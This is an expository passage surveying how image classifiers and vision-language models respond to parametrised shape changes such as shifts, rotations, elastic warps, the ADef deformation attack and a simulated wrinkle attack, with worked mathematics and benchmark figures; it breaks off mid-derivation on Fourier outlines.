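# Robustness of image classifiers to parametrised shape variation

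## Pixel changes and shape changes as tests of a classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes in a digital image and puts out a label, such as "horse" or "7". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which engineers train on labelled examples instead of programming with rules. The input is a long list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue brightness value at every pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers, usually scaled to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). The network turns this list into one score per possible label. Write F_k(x) for the score of label k on image x. The classifier's answer is then

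K(x) = the label k with the highest score F_k(x).

Accuracy is the share of test images, none of them used in training, on which K(x) equals the correct label y. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and 91.0% on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Those figures are for unaltered photographs. A classifier is robust if its answer stays right when the image changes in some way that ought not to matter, and it can be robust only to a stated set of changes. Researchers have defined that set mainly by limiting how far each pixel value may move or by allowing a range for a few numbers that control geometry.

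### The pixel attack

Take an image x with correct label y. A pixel attack looks for a list of changes δ, one for each number in x, such that

K(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the bound. Two common measures of size are the maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞, which is the largest change to any single value, and the Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂, which is the square root of the sum of squared changes. A bound on the Euclidean norm allows a large change at one pixel if the others barely change. The images within the bound make up the norm ball around x. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard with maximum-norm bounds of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and Bunzel's 2026 comparison uses the same bounds. Image files usually store brightness in 256 levels, so a bound of 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight levels in either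 direction.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly everywhere in the ball. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size; the problem is NP-hard even with a single layer. Testers instead estimate it by attacking the classifier. They calculate which direction to change each value to make the correct label less likely, take a small step, bring any value that has changed by more than ε back within that limit, and repeat. A successful attack proves that the classifier fails on that image, but an unsuccessful attack may just be too weak, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison correctly labels 93.6% of unaltered photographs and 75.28% under attack.

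Testing a classifier with small pixel changes is simple and well defined, and it requires no theory of how images are formed. In *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018) accept this but object that pixels record light reflected from a physical scene, and that making a separate small adjustment to each one corresponds to nothing that happens in front of a camera. Croce and colleagues partly agree, calling robustness to small pixel changes necessary but not sufficient.

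### The parametrised alternative

Let T be a rule that turns x into a changed version T(x; θ), where θ is a short list of numbers, and let Θ be the set of values the tester allows. The test now looks for

θ in Θ such that K(T(x; θ)) ≠ y.

The starting point x may be a photograph, or it may be a 3D model from which T draws one. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, give about the plainest case. Their T turns a picture by an angle φ about its centre and then slides it, so that the content at position (u, v) moves to

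(u cos φ − v sin φ + a, u sin φ + v cos φ + b).

Three numbers, θ = (φ, a, b), describe the change. Θ allows rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image width in each direction. Liu and colleagues similarly bound changes to a scene's lighting and geometry, and use the term "parametric norm-balls". In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019) use the term "parametric transformations" for edits to chosen attributes of an image, which they test on photographs of faces.

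*Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks* (Wang, Yong and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed outline with only 51 coefficients, whereas a pixel attack on an image of the same size involves choosing more than 50,000 values.

### An edge that moves by one pixel

It would be natural to suppose that a slight change of geometry is also a slight change of pixels, and so that the pixel test already covers it. One row of pixels is enough to show otherwise. Let the row cross from a black region into a white one:

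0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1

Now move the edge one pixel to the right:

0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1

Moving the edge by one pixel changes a value from 1 to 0, so ‖δ‖∞ = 1.0. This is about 32 times the common CIFAR-10 bound of 8/255 and 64 times the ImageNet bound of 4/255, though a person would hardly notice the change. The change also exceeds the leaderboard's Euclidean bound of 0.5. If the edge runs the full height of a CIFAR-10 image, 32 pixels change in all three colour channels, and ‖δ‖₂ is √96, or about 9.8.

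Conversely, a pixel attack inside the ball can raise a black pixel to at most 0.031 and lower a white one to no less than 0.969. Changes this small can add a faint pattern to the image but cannot visibly shift the edge. How much the two tests differ depends on how sharp the image is. If brightness rises from black to white over 32 pixels instead of one, neighbouring pixels differ by 1/32, and a one-pixel shift falls just inside the ball. The ball therefore allows small shifts in soft shading but not in crisp outlines, which carry most of the information about shape.

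A small shift or rotation can produce an image far from the original in the maximum norm. Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018) show this in *ADef* with a handwritten digit, shifted by two pixels in one direction and one in the other, or rotated by 10 degrees. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) adds that a change with a small norm can alter what people perceive, for instance by removing an important edge. The pixel test and the geometric test therefore cover largely different sets of images, and a good score on one does not imply a good score on the other. Engstrom and colleagues also found that the two kinds of robustness are largely independent in trained networks.

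Tiny shifts are a problem for newer networks too. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model (one trained on images and text together), on whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies. The model's output was "yes" for the original picture, but "no" after they made a barely visible shift of two pixels to the left.

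### What counts as a change of shape

In geometry, a figure's shape is what remains after setting aside its position, size and orientation. By that definition, Engstrom's test does not change an object's shape, because it only shifts and rotates the object within the picture. These changes are a proxy for shape change. They move outlines across the pixel grid, and a classifier that fails on them has some weakness with geometry, but they do not show how it responds when the object's proportions change.

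A change in pose is another stand-in for a change in shape. Turning a mug so that its handle points at the camera changes its outline in the photograph considerably, but the mug itself keeps the same shape. Distortions of the image plane, which bend the flat picture, come closer to a shape change because they alter outlines directly. However, they act on the picture rather than the object, and they can distort the background too. Even a plain stretch is ambiguous, because an oval outline may belong to an oval plate or to a round plate seen at an angle. Only edits to the object's own geometry, such as a redrawn outline or a reshaped 3D model, change shape in the strict sense.

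Texture, the pattern and colour of a surface, is also distinct from shape. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an apple's outline filled with banana skin, which is confusing because shape and texture are each informative on their own.

A test can have few parameters and change only an image's colours, not the shapes in it. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) shifted the hue of every pixel by one amount and the saturation by another. They left brightness unchanged, which preserves the object's structure. When they tried up to 1,000 random settings per image, the accuracy of VGG16, a standard network, on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.6% to 5.7%.

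### Random, grid and worst-case testing

Once T and Θ are fixed, the tester still has to choose which values of θ to try, and that choice determines what the result means.

Random testing draws θ from a stated distribution and reports average accuracy. This estimates how often the classifier will be wrong when such changes occur by chance in ordinary use, and the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the distribution matches those conditions. Worst-case search looks for any θ in Θ that produces an error, and counts an image as a success only if it finds none. It is suited to security, or to anyone who wants a guarantee over a range. Its result depends heavily on the limits of Θ, but not on how often each setting occurs in practice. Grid testing tries a fixed list of evenly spaced settings. It shows where in the range the errors lie, and the tester can report either the average over the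 grid or the worst point on it.

Engstrom and colleagues used a grid of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, giving 775 versions of every image. For ordinary networks, the worst point on the grid cut accuracy from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10, from 76% to 31% on ImageNet, and from 99% to 26% on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Random settings from the same range reduced accuracy much less, though still by up to 30%. The team also drew k settings at random and kept the worst; as k grows, the result moves from the random figure towards the grid figure. Following the gradient, the standard method for pixel attacks, worked poorly because the classifier's error as a function of angle and shift has many separate peaks, and the search gets stuck on a low one. A grid can also miss errors that fall between its steps. With 31 angles between −30 and 30 degrees, the steps are two degrees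 wide, so an error at one degree is missed and the worst-case accuracy from the grid is again an upper bound on the true one.

Pixel changes also show a gap between random and worst-case results. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) set out to explain why networks that fail under worst-case changes are fairly robust to random noise. They derived bounds for cases in between, where an attacker may search only within a random subspace of limited dimension. The fewer the dimensions, the closer the result is to that for random noise. These bounds do not carry over to rotations, which are neither random directions in pixel space nor small steps. On Engstrom's grid, an attacker with only three parameters causes large losses, whereas the bounds would suggest very small ones for a random subspace of three dimensions.

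The same set of trials can produce two quite different headlines. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, changed test pictures for vision-language models and computed two measures:

- flip rate = changed pictures that get a new answer ÷ all changed pictures
- vulnerability = original pictures with at least one changed version that gets a new answer ÷ all original pictures

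Under small shifts, Qwen3-VL-2B had a flip rate of 6.2% and a vulnerability of 16.8%. Rosenfeld and colleagues report 8% and 19% for shifts on the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Neither measure is more correct, but vulnerability can only rise or stay the same as the tester adds settings, so it means little without the list of settings. For shrinking a picture, Wani and colleagues report 7.9% on both measures.

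Rosenfeld's list has eight shifts, from 16 pixels left to 16 pixels right in steps of four. If each shifted picture independently had an 8% chance of a flip, about half of all pictures would flip at least once. Only 19% did, so the instability seems to be concentrated in a minority of pictures.

A flip can also correct an error. In the trials by Wani and colleagues, shifts flipped 694 predictions from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right. Average accuracy would barely change because these flips nearly cancel out, which is a reason to be wary of random tests that report only average accuracy.

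### Three demands on a shape test

However the shape is changed, an error counts against the classifier only if people would still give the object its original name. Hosseini and Poovendran write this condition as Ω(x*) = Ω(x) while F(x*) ≠ F(x), where Ω is human vision, F is the classifier, x is the original image and x* is the changed one. Pixel tests are supposed to meet the condition by keeping ε small, but they sometimes fail to. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people CIFAR-10 images that had been attacked within the 8/255 ball, and estimate from this small study that about 10% no longer fit their label. Shape changes are more likely to break the condition, because an object's name often depends on its shape. A mug widened far enough becomes a bowl. The name can also change when the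 shape stays the same, as when a "d" rotated by 180° becomes a "p". People therefore need to check the labels, a problem that comes up again with generative editing.

The parameters must also be interpretable. If a classifier fails at 12 degrees, an engineer knows what to look for, and anyone can judge whether 12 degrees is a lot. Nobody can do this for a failure at coefficient seven equal to 2.3 without knowing what that coefficient does to the object. Without that interpretation, the limits of Θ are arbitrary, and so is any distribution used for random testing. Liu and colleagues argue for physical parameters largely because these allow much bigger changes than a pixel bound does before the picture stops looking real.

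Finally, a test of robustness to shape should change only shape. In *OOD-CV*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) treat object shape, 3D pose, texture, surroundings and weather as separate nuisance factors, properties that vary without changing the correct label. They collected photographs that were unusual in one factor and discarded those that were unusual in several. The factors do unequal harm. ResNet-50, a widely used network, lost 16.0 percentage points in unfamiliar weather and 6.5 in unfamiliar surroundings, so a test that mixed the two could not show how much of the loss came from each.

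Artificial changes also introduce artefacts. When Engstrom and colleagues rotated pictures, black wedges appeared in the corners, and they repeated the test with mirrored content filling those areas. A cyclic shift pushes a strip of the picture off one side and brings it back on the other, which no camera does. For that reason, *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), a study of shift-resistant networks, also moves a cropping window across a larger photograph, so that new scenery enters at the border as it would if the camera moved.

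## Warping an image with a displacement field

A warp bends a flat picture as though someone had printed it on a rubber sheet and pulled. The instructions for the pulling are a displacement field τ, which attaches an arrow τ(s) to every point s of the new image. The warped image is

x'(s) = x(s + τ(s)).

A program sets the brightness of the new image at s by copying the brightness of the old image at s + τ(s). The picture therefore moves in the opposite direction to the arrows τ(s). If every arrow points one pixel to the right, the picture moves one pixel to the left. A shift uses the same arrow everywhere, and a small rotation uses arrows that lengthen with distance from the centre. Less regular fields can bend a straight edge, or widen one part of an object while narrowing another.

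An unconstrained displacement field on a 224-by-224 image has two numbers per pixel, or 100,352 in total, which is too many for a short list of shape parameters. Testers usually generate the field from a formula with a few adjustable numbers, or smooth it so that neighbouring pixels have similar displacements.

### Values between pixels

The position s + τ(s) rarely falls exactly on a pixel, so the program has to estimate a brightness from the pixels around it, usually by bilinear interpolation. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt give an example in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003). A pixel at (0, 0) has the arrow (1.75, −0.5), which ends in a square with the values 3 and 7 at its upper corners and 5 and 9 at its lower ones. Three quarters of the way along the top edge, the value is 3 + 0.75 × 4 = 6, and at the same place on the bottom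 edge it is 5 + 0.75 × 4 = 8. The arrow ends halfway between the two edges, so the new value is 7.

Interpolation also blurs the image. If stripes one pixel wide, with values 0 1 0 1 0 1, are shifted by half a pixel, each new value lies halfway between 0 and 1, and the stripes become an even grey. A classifier may therefore fail on a warped photograph because fine detail has been lost rather than because an outline has moved.

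### When a warp folds

A warp folds if it reverses the order of neighbouring points, so that a strip of the picture appears as its own mirror image. Along a single row, the program looks up position u + τ(u) for each new position u. These lookups keep their order as long as

1 + τ'(u) > 0,

where τ' is the slope of τ. The slope matters here and the length of the arrows does not. A shift by half the width of the picture never folds, because its slope is zero.

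In two dimensions the displacement has a horizontal part τ₁ and a vertical part τ₂, and the condition becomes

(1 + ∂τ₁/∂u)(1 + ∂τ₂/∂v) − (∂τ₁/∂v)(∂τ₂/∂u) > 0.

The left side is the Jacobian determinant, the factor by which the lookup map enlarges a tiny patch. *A fast and robust patient specific Finite Element mesh registration technique* (2010), a paper on fitting anatomical models to patients, explains that the map stretches space where the determinant is above 1, compresses it where the determinant is below 1, and folds nowhere if the determinant is positive everywhere. The visual effect on a warped image is the opposite. Where the determinant is 2, each patch of the new image draws on a patch twice as large in the old one, so the content there looks smaller.

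On a 224-pixel row with u running from 0 to 1, the displacement τ(u) = 0.02 sin(πu) is zero at both ends and largest in the middle, where it moves the content by 0.02 × 224, or about 4.5 pixels. Its slope never exceeds 0.02π ≈ 0.063, so 1 + τ' stays between 0.94 and 1.06 and the warp does not fold the row. Most people would not notice the change.

With the same amplitude but 20 half-waves across the row, the displacement is τ(u) = 0.02 sin(20πu). No point moves further than before, but the steepest slope is 0.02 × 20π ≈ 1.26, and 1 + τ' falls to −0.26. New pixels 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13 take their values from old positions 11.59, 11.48, 11.25, 11.00 and 10.83. The order has reversed, and less than one pixel's worth of content fills five pixels. The content at old position 11.2 appears three times, near positions 7.1, 11.2 and 15.3. Ten such reversed strips run across the picture. At this amplitude,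 the warp is free of folds up to 15 half-waves and folds from 16 onwards, so limiting only the length of the arrows does not rule out folding.

A program has to check this condition on a grid of pixels. *On Finite Difference Jacobian Computation in Deformable Image Registration* (2022) considers the small triangle formed by a pixel and two of its neighbours, and defines the triangle as folded if the warp reverses its orientation. The paper proves that the warp avoids this if and only if the determinant, computed from differences between these pixels, is positive. A warp can pass this check at every grid point and still fold somewhere in between. *Certified folding-free deformable image registration* (2026) addresses this problem for 3D medical scans. In that setting, the determinant inside each grid cell is a polynomial, so a program can rigorously establish whether it stays positive throughout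 the cell. If it is positive throughout every cell and the warp leaves the border of the image fixed, the whole map is one-to-one. The fixed border matters because a map can be free of folds around every point and still wrap over itself on a larger scale.

Limiting the size of each displacement also prevents folding and takes less computation. In the 2010 registration paper, each node of a grid with spacing L displaces the points around it, with a weight that changes by at most 3√3/(2L) per unit of distance. A single step therefore cannot fold if every node's displacement is shorter than 2L/(3√3), about 0.38 of the grid spacing. Applying many such steps in turn produces larger warps that are still free of folds, because a composition of fold-free maps is also fold-free.

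### Random elastic distortion

Simard and colleagues wanted more training data for recognising handwritten digits. They reasoned that handwriting varies partly because hand muscles oscillate while inertia damps the movement, and they imitated this with random warps. They gave each pixel a horizontal and a vertical displacement, both drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They then averaged each displacement with its neighbours using a Gaussian filter of width σ, and multiplied the result by a factor α.

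The width σ determines the character of the warp. With almost no smoothing, each pixel moves independently and the picture breaks up into noise. With very heavy smoothing, all the arrows become nearly equal and the picture merely shifts. In between, the digit bends like rubber. (Maximum-entropy deformations, which come up in a later section, build random fields from sine waves instead.)

For images 29 pixels wide, the best settings were σ = 4 and α = 34. Gaussian smoothing reduces the random displacements to a typical size of about 0.16α/σ in each direction, here 1.4 pixels, and gives a typical slope of about 0.12α/σ², here 0.24. A fold would need a slope more than four times the typical one, so these warps almost never fold. Training with elastic distortion instead of shifts, rotations and skews reduced the error on test digits from 0.6% to 0.4% for a small convolutional network, and from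 1.1% to 0.7% for a simpler network without convolutions. This suggests that most digits distorted at this strength still matched their labels, since training on many wrongly labelled digits would more likely have raised the error.

The formula for the slope also shows that the strength of an elastic distortion depends on σ as well as α. Doubling σ at fixed α halves the displacement and cuts the slope to a quarter.

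### ADef: solving for a small deformation

Random displacement fields show how well a classifier handles typical bending. ADef, a 2018 algorithm by Alaifari and colleagues, finds the smallest bending that changes the classification, using the same mathematics as a pixel attack.

Let l be the correct label, k a rival label, and f = F_k − F_l the rival's lead. At the start f is negative. ADef calculates how f would respond if the content at each point moved slightly. That response, D(s), is the product of two quantities: how sensitive f is to the brightness at s, and how steeply the brightness changes there. For small arrows,

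f(warped image) ≈ f(x) + Σ D(s)·τ(s).

The algorithm sets the right side to zero, the point where the two labels tie. Many fields satisfy this one equation, and the one with the smallest sum of squared displacements is

τ(s) = −f(x) D(s) / Σ|D|².

Suppose the rival class's score is 2 below the current class's, and only two points affect the difference, closing it by 3 and 1 per pixel of movement. The sum of squares is 3² + 1² = 10, so the points move by 2 × 3/10 = 0.6 and 2 × 1/10 = 0.2 pixels, and the predicted gain is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2 = 2. D is zero where brightness is uniform, so points there don't move and the deformation is concentrated along edges.

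The classifier is not linear, so ADef smooths the field with a Gaussian filter, applies it, and repeats the calculation on the warped image until the label changes. This usually took four to seven rounds. Alaifari and colleagues counted a success only if no point had moved by more than three pixels. ADef succeeded on 98.94% of the ImageNet photographs that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly, and on 99.78% of those that ResNet-101 had. Both were standard networks at the time. The longest arrow averaged 0.60 pixels for Inception-v3 and 0.56 for ResNet-101. The largest change to a pixel value averaged about 0.2, roughly twelve times the 4/255 bound of the usual ImageNet pixel test, although the pictures looked the same.

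Smoothing the displacement field partly shows how much ADef's success depends on shape, because a smooth field bends whole contours while a rough one moves pixels individually. Without smoothing, ADef succeeded on 99.12% of the images for Inception-v3. The rate fell to 86.66% with a filter width of 4 pixels and to 67.54% with a width of 8, while the average longest arrow doubled to 1.17 pixels. Broad bending still fools the network in most cases, but fine distortions need shorter arrows. ADef limits the length of the arrows but not how sharply they change between neighbouring pixels, so it doesn't rule out small folds.

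There are two further reasons for caution. In the main ImageNet test, ADef always targeted the label that the network ranked second, and with a thousand classes that label is often similar to the top one. On handwritten digits, the deformation sometimes changed the digit itself, and misclassifying such a digit is only weak evidence against the classifier. Alaifari and colleagues point to a 4 whose top had curved towards that of a 9.

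Attacks derived from this one are still in use. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes one among its five test attacks. The derived attack starts from a random displacement field and adjusts it step by step, with a penalty for roughness instead of ADef's filter.

### VLM-RobustBench

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) provides the broadest figures on elastic distortion for current models. It tests 11 open vision-language models from four families (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3) on altered pictures. It uses 42 kinds of alteration at low, middle and high strength, plus seven with no strength setting, such as flipping the picture, for a total of 133 settings. The models answer multiple-choice questions about each picture instead of naming an object. Most of the results below are for the nine models that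 answered directly, without a long chain of reasoning first, on 869 questions from MMBench, a general test of visual understanding.

The largest loss in the study, 34 percentage points, is often the figure that stands for its findings on geometry. It belongs to upsampling, which enlarges the picture by interpolation and bends nothing. The figures for elastic distortion alone are these:

| Accuracy lost on MMBench (percentage points) | Low (α = 30) | Middle (α = 80) | High (α = 180) |
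|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, average of three models | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 |
| InternVL3.5, average of three models | 0.8 | 7.9 | 26.3 |
| Molmo2, average of two models | – | – | 24.7 |
| Gemma 3, one model | – | 6.7 | 23.4 |

At high strength, the nine models lost between 23.2 and 28.8 points. They lost 46.7 points on average without the picture, so strong elastic distortion removes a little over half of the picture's contribution. Between 26% and 32% of all questions went from a right answer to a wrong one, and few went from wrong to right. On MMMU-Pro, a set of harder questions from academic subjects, the models lost between 4.0 and 13.9 points, but even undistorted pictures help them less there. Qwen3-VL-4B lost 7.4 points to the distortion on that set, slightly more than the 7.1 it lost without the picture.

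Elastic distortion does far more harm than rotation. A rotation by 30 degrees, the high setting, is not among the five worst alterations for any of the nine models on MMBench. It therefore lowered Qwen3-VL-30B's score by at most 5.7 points, compared with 23.2 for elastic distortion. Saxena and colleagues suggest that the weakness arises because most of these models cut a picture into square patches, and a distortion rearranges the contents of the patches so that they no longer match what the model has learned. The rotation result counts somewhat against this hypothesis, because a rotation by 30 degrees also rearranges the contents of nearly every patch.

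Interpolation could account for part of the drop in accuracy. Upsampling lowers accuracy even more than strong elastic distortion does, although it preserves every proportion. Some forms of resampling evidently harm these models' performance, and an elastic warp resamples the whole image. Testing with matched blur but no bending would separate the effect of interpolation from that of the shape change.

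### Would people still recognise the picture?

Saxena and colleagues chose settings that make the pictures look progressively worse, and they describe the high ones as strongly degraded, but they did not test people on them. They anticipate the objection that the pictures are ruined, and reply that visible damage is a poor predictor of difficulty. Their best example is glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels. At low strength it lowers scores by 8.1 points on average, although the picture stays easy to read.

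That reply works for glass blur but not for elastic distortion, which at low strength lowers the scores of the Qwen and InternVL models by only 0.8 points. The paper also groups mild elastic distortion with the alterations that often do more harm than severe changes of colour or compression. For the Qwen models, though, severe darkening reduces scores by 4.0 points and severe compression by 0.3, so mild elastic distortion does more harm than severe compression but less than severe darkening. The large losses all occur at a strength at which nobody has shown that people can still read the picture.

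The paper lists α but no smoothing width, so the published settings do not determine how strong the warp is. If the program follows Simard's recipe, α = 180 with σ = 10 moves points by about 3 pixels in each direction, with a typical slope of 0.2. This warp rarely folds and would look mild in a photograph of ordinary size. With σ = 4, the same α gives displacements of about 7 pixels and a typical slope of 1.3. Roughly a fifth of the neighbouring points along each row would swap places, and small print or a thin outline would be lost.

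A smooth warp without folds can still make an object unrecognisable, and psychologists use such warps for that purpose. *The large-scale organization of shape processing in the ventral and dorsal pathways*, a study of how the brain handles shape, repeatedly applied a field of random cosine waves to each picture. At the strongest level, people could no longer tell what the object was, though it still had a clear boundary and a fairly even texture. *A Phone in a Basket Looks Like a Knife in a Cup*, a study of how people see relations between objects, used the same kind of warp and chose its strength based on people's recognition of the objects. A robustness test could set its maximum warp strength in the same way.

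The limit would also depend on the question. A bus is still recognisable at distortions well beyond those that make the number on its front unreadable, and MMBench contains questions about objects, text and diagrams.

*Constructive Distortion* (2025) uses warps to improve the answers of multimodal models, enlarging the parts of a picture that matter for a question and compressing the rest. Its warps stretch pictures only along rows and columns and never reverse the order of points. The paper also compared the internal features that pictures produce in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The features of pictures stretched along the axes stayed close to those of ordinary pictures, unlike the features of freely bent ones. The paper suggests this is because CLIP's training already includes random cropping and resizing, which stretch pictures along the same axes. A model's tolerance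 for a warp may therefore depend less on how far points move than on whether its training included similar movements.

### The wrinkle attack

Creasing a poster or crumpling a shirt bends the picture printed on it. *When Surfaces Lie* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) searches for the worst case of this bending using a small number of parameters. It simulates the wrinkles on a computer rather than photographing creased objects.

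It begins with a height field z(u, v), an imaginary relief map laid over the picture. The relief is a sum of ripples that spread from randomly placed centres and fade with distance. At distance d from its centre, a ripple has the height

a · sin(ωπd) · exp(−λd),

where a is its strength, ω its frequency and λ the rate at which it fades. There are two to four large ripples, four to six medium ones, which mix a sine with a cosine, and six to eight small ones.

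The slope of the relief then supplies the displacement field:

τ = (γ_u ∂z/∂u, γ_v ∂z/∂v),

with both factors γ between 0.4 and 0.6. Points move most where the relief is steepest, and bilinear interpolation fills in the warped picture.

Next comes a brightness map. The program rescales the relief to run from 0 at its lowest point to 1 at its highest, calls the result ẑ, and multiplies every pixel of the warped picture by

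L = b + βẑ,

with b between 0.4 and 0.8 and β between 0.2 and 0.4. This imitates the light and shade on a creased surface.

Finally, a genetic algorithm searches the parameters. It keeps a population of eight settings, scores the picture each produces, and recombines and alters the best to make the next generation, scoring up to 350 pictures per photograph. It uses the model's output probabilities but does not need access to its internal workings. The score of a correctly classified picture combines the model's uncertainty about the label with the picture's similarity to the original. Misclassified pictures always rank above correctly classified ones, and are ranked among themselves by similarity to the original.

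Under the printed formula, a larger weight on similarity should make the pictures look better and the attack weaker. In one check, Hu and colleagues report that it made the pictures look worse and the attack stronger, so their program may differ from the formula.

The formulas also do not describe a smooth deformation. At the centre of a sine ripple, the relief forms a sharp point, like the bottom of a funnel. The slope there leads outward in every direction, so the displacement reverses abruptly across the centre and the warp tears. The size of the tear depends on units that the paper leaves unclear. If u and v run from 0 to 1, a single ripple with a = γ = 0.4 and ω = 1 moves points near its centre by 0.4 × 0.4 × π ≈ 0.5, or half the width of the picture. Hu and colleagues describe their pictures as visually subtle, so the program presumably uses another scale, perhaps with the slope per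 pixel. Nothing in the method prevents folding, and nobody can calculate how often folds occur without knowing the scale and the frequency ranges.

### What "random" means

Hu and colleagues tested four versions of CLIP on 300 photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, with ten photographs for each of 30 kinds of object. The models had to pick the right name from a list. The setup and the scores for rival attacks follow a study of lighting by Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, which makes it possible to put the two side by side:

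| Accuracy (%) | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI's CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 97 | 98 | 98 | 93 |
| Lighting, random | 71 | 81 | 93 | 67 |
| Lighting, best | 46 | 64 | 84 | 51 |
| Wrinkles, "random" | 52 | 68 | 75 | 53 |
| Wrinkles, "best" | 43 | 58 | 66 | 42 |

"Best" is the result of the genetic search. Hu and colleagues never define "random". It most likely means samples generated without optimisation, as it does in the lighting study, whose protocol the wrinkle study follows. It could also mean a random search that keeps the most damaging of many draws, which would be a weak form of worst-case search.

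The "random" wrinkles cause between 72% and 83% of the loss that the "best" ones cause. For lighting, the share is between 36% and 62%. If each photograph got a single unselected draw, most of the damage from wrinkles occurs without an adversary, and the allowed range consists largely of pictures that these models get wrong. That would be a more serious finding than a few bad settings, provided that people can still name the objects. Hu and colleagues did not test this with people. They had GPT-4o rate how natural the pictures looked, which does not measure whether the objects are still recognisable. On a four-point scale, the unaltered photographs scored 3.65, the "random" pictures between 2.47 and 2.89, and the "best" between 2.29 and 2.72.

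The altered images also misled larger models that describe images or answer questions about them. Accuracy, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 68% to 45% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 45% to 14% for OpenFlamingo. Both models process images with the same version of CLIP that the search had targeted, so the transfer is less surprising than it would be between unrelated systems.

### Is it the bending or the brightness?

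The brightness map is less mild than Hu and colleagues suggest when they present the attack as mainly a structural deformation with mild variation in appearance. At the middle of both ranges, b = 0.6 and β = 0.3, it dims the picture to between 60% and 90% of its original brightness. Across three quarters of the permitted combinations of b and β, the brightness factor L never exceeds 1, so no pixel becomes brighter and nearly all become darker. Where L = 0.6, the brightness map alone changes a white area by 0.4, about 25 times the usual ImageNet pixel bound.

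Changes in colour and brightness, such as Hosseini and Poovendran's hue shifts, can cause errors without any geometric change. Chen, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Explore the Transformation Space for Adversarial Images*, searched these changes separately from spatial ones. They fooled classifiers by applying the same formula for mixing and shifting the colour channels to every pixel, and adding rotations and similar movements made the attack stronger.

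Uniform dimming probably matters little for the wrinkle result. In the benchmark by Saxena and colleagues, reducing brightness to 30% lowered the Qwen models' scores by only 0.2 points. Uneven light can matter more. Liu and colleagues tested it on the same four CLIP models used in the wrinkle study. They placed three imaginary lamps in each photograph, each with a position, an intensity and a radius, and had a generative model relight the scene to match. A search over the lamp settings reduced accuracy to between 46% and 84%. Accuracy under wrinkles was lower than this by 3, 6, 18 and 9 points, in the order of the table, and the wrinkle search used far fewer trials per photograph, 350 against about 4,000.

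Those differences do not measure how much shape contributes. The generative model redraws the picture and may change more than its light, while the wrinkle method uses a simple multiplication that follows the same relief as the bending. Based on the table, bending might account for most of the wrinkle attack's effect on EVA-CLIP and very little of it on OpenCLIP.

The comparison of ripple sizes also doesn't show whether the bending or the change in brightness fooled the models. Small ripples alone generally fooled them more often than large or medium ones alone, much as ADef succeeded more often with rough fields. But small ripples also produce a finer pattern of light and dark, and each version of the test changed both the bending and the brightness. Hu and colleagues don't report the two runs that would separate these effects, one with L fixed at 1, so that the picture only bends, and one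 with τ fixed at 0, so that only its brightness changes.

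## Drawing outlines from Fourier coefficients

A white silhouette on a black background has no surface pattern or shading, so the label a classifier gives it can depend only on the silhouette's outline, position and size. This avoids a problem with the wrinkle attack, where the effects of bending and brightness are hard to separate. Wang and colleagues describe such outlines with a short list of numbers and use the classifier's gradient to find values that produce a chosen label.

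### A curve built from turning arrows

Let the complex number f + ig stand for the point at horizontal position f and vertical position g. A point travels once round the outline while t runs from 0 to 2π, and its position is

F(t) = Σ c_k e^{ikt}, with k running from −K to K.

Each term is an arrow of length |c_k| that makes |k| turns during the circuit, anticlockwise if k is positive and clockwise if it is negative. Laid end to end, the arrows lead to the point F(t). The arrow c_0 does not turn, so it sets the position of the outline. On its own, c_1 draws a circle, and adding c_{-1} stretches the circle into an ellipse. Faster arrows add finer detail, up to the limit K. Every arrow is back where it began when t reaches 2π, so the outline always closes.

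Take c_1 = 1 and c_{-2} = 0.2, with all other coefficients zero. Then

F(t) = e^{it} + 0.2e^{−2it} and |F(t)|² = 1.04 + 0.4 cos 3t.

The cosine peaks three times per circuit, so the outline has three lobes. It is 1.2 from the centre at the tip of each lobe and 0.8 from the centre midway between lobes. It looks like a triangle with rounded corners.

The same calculation works for any single coefficient added to c_1:

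c_1 e^{it} + c_k e^{ikt} = e^{it}(c_1 + c_k e^{i(k−1)t}).

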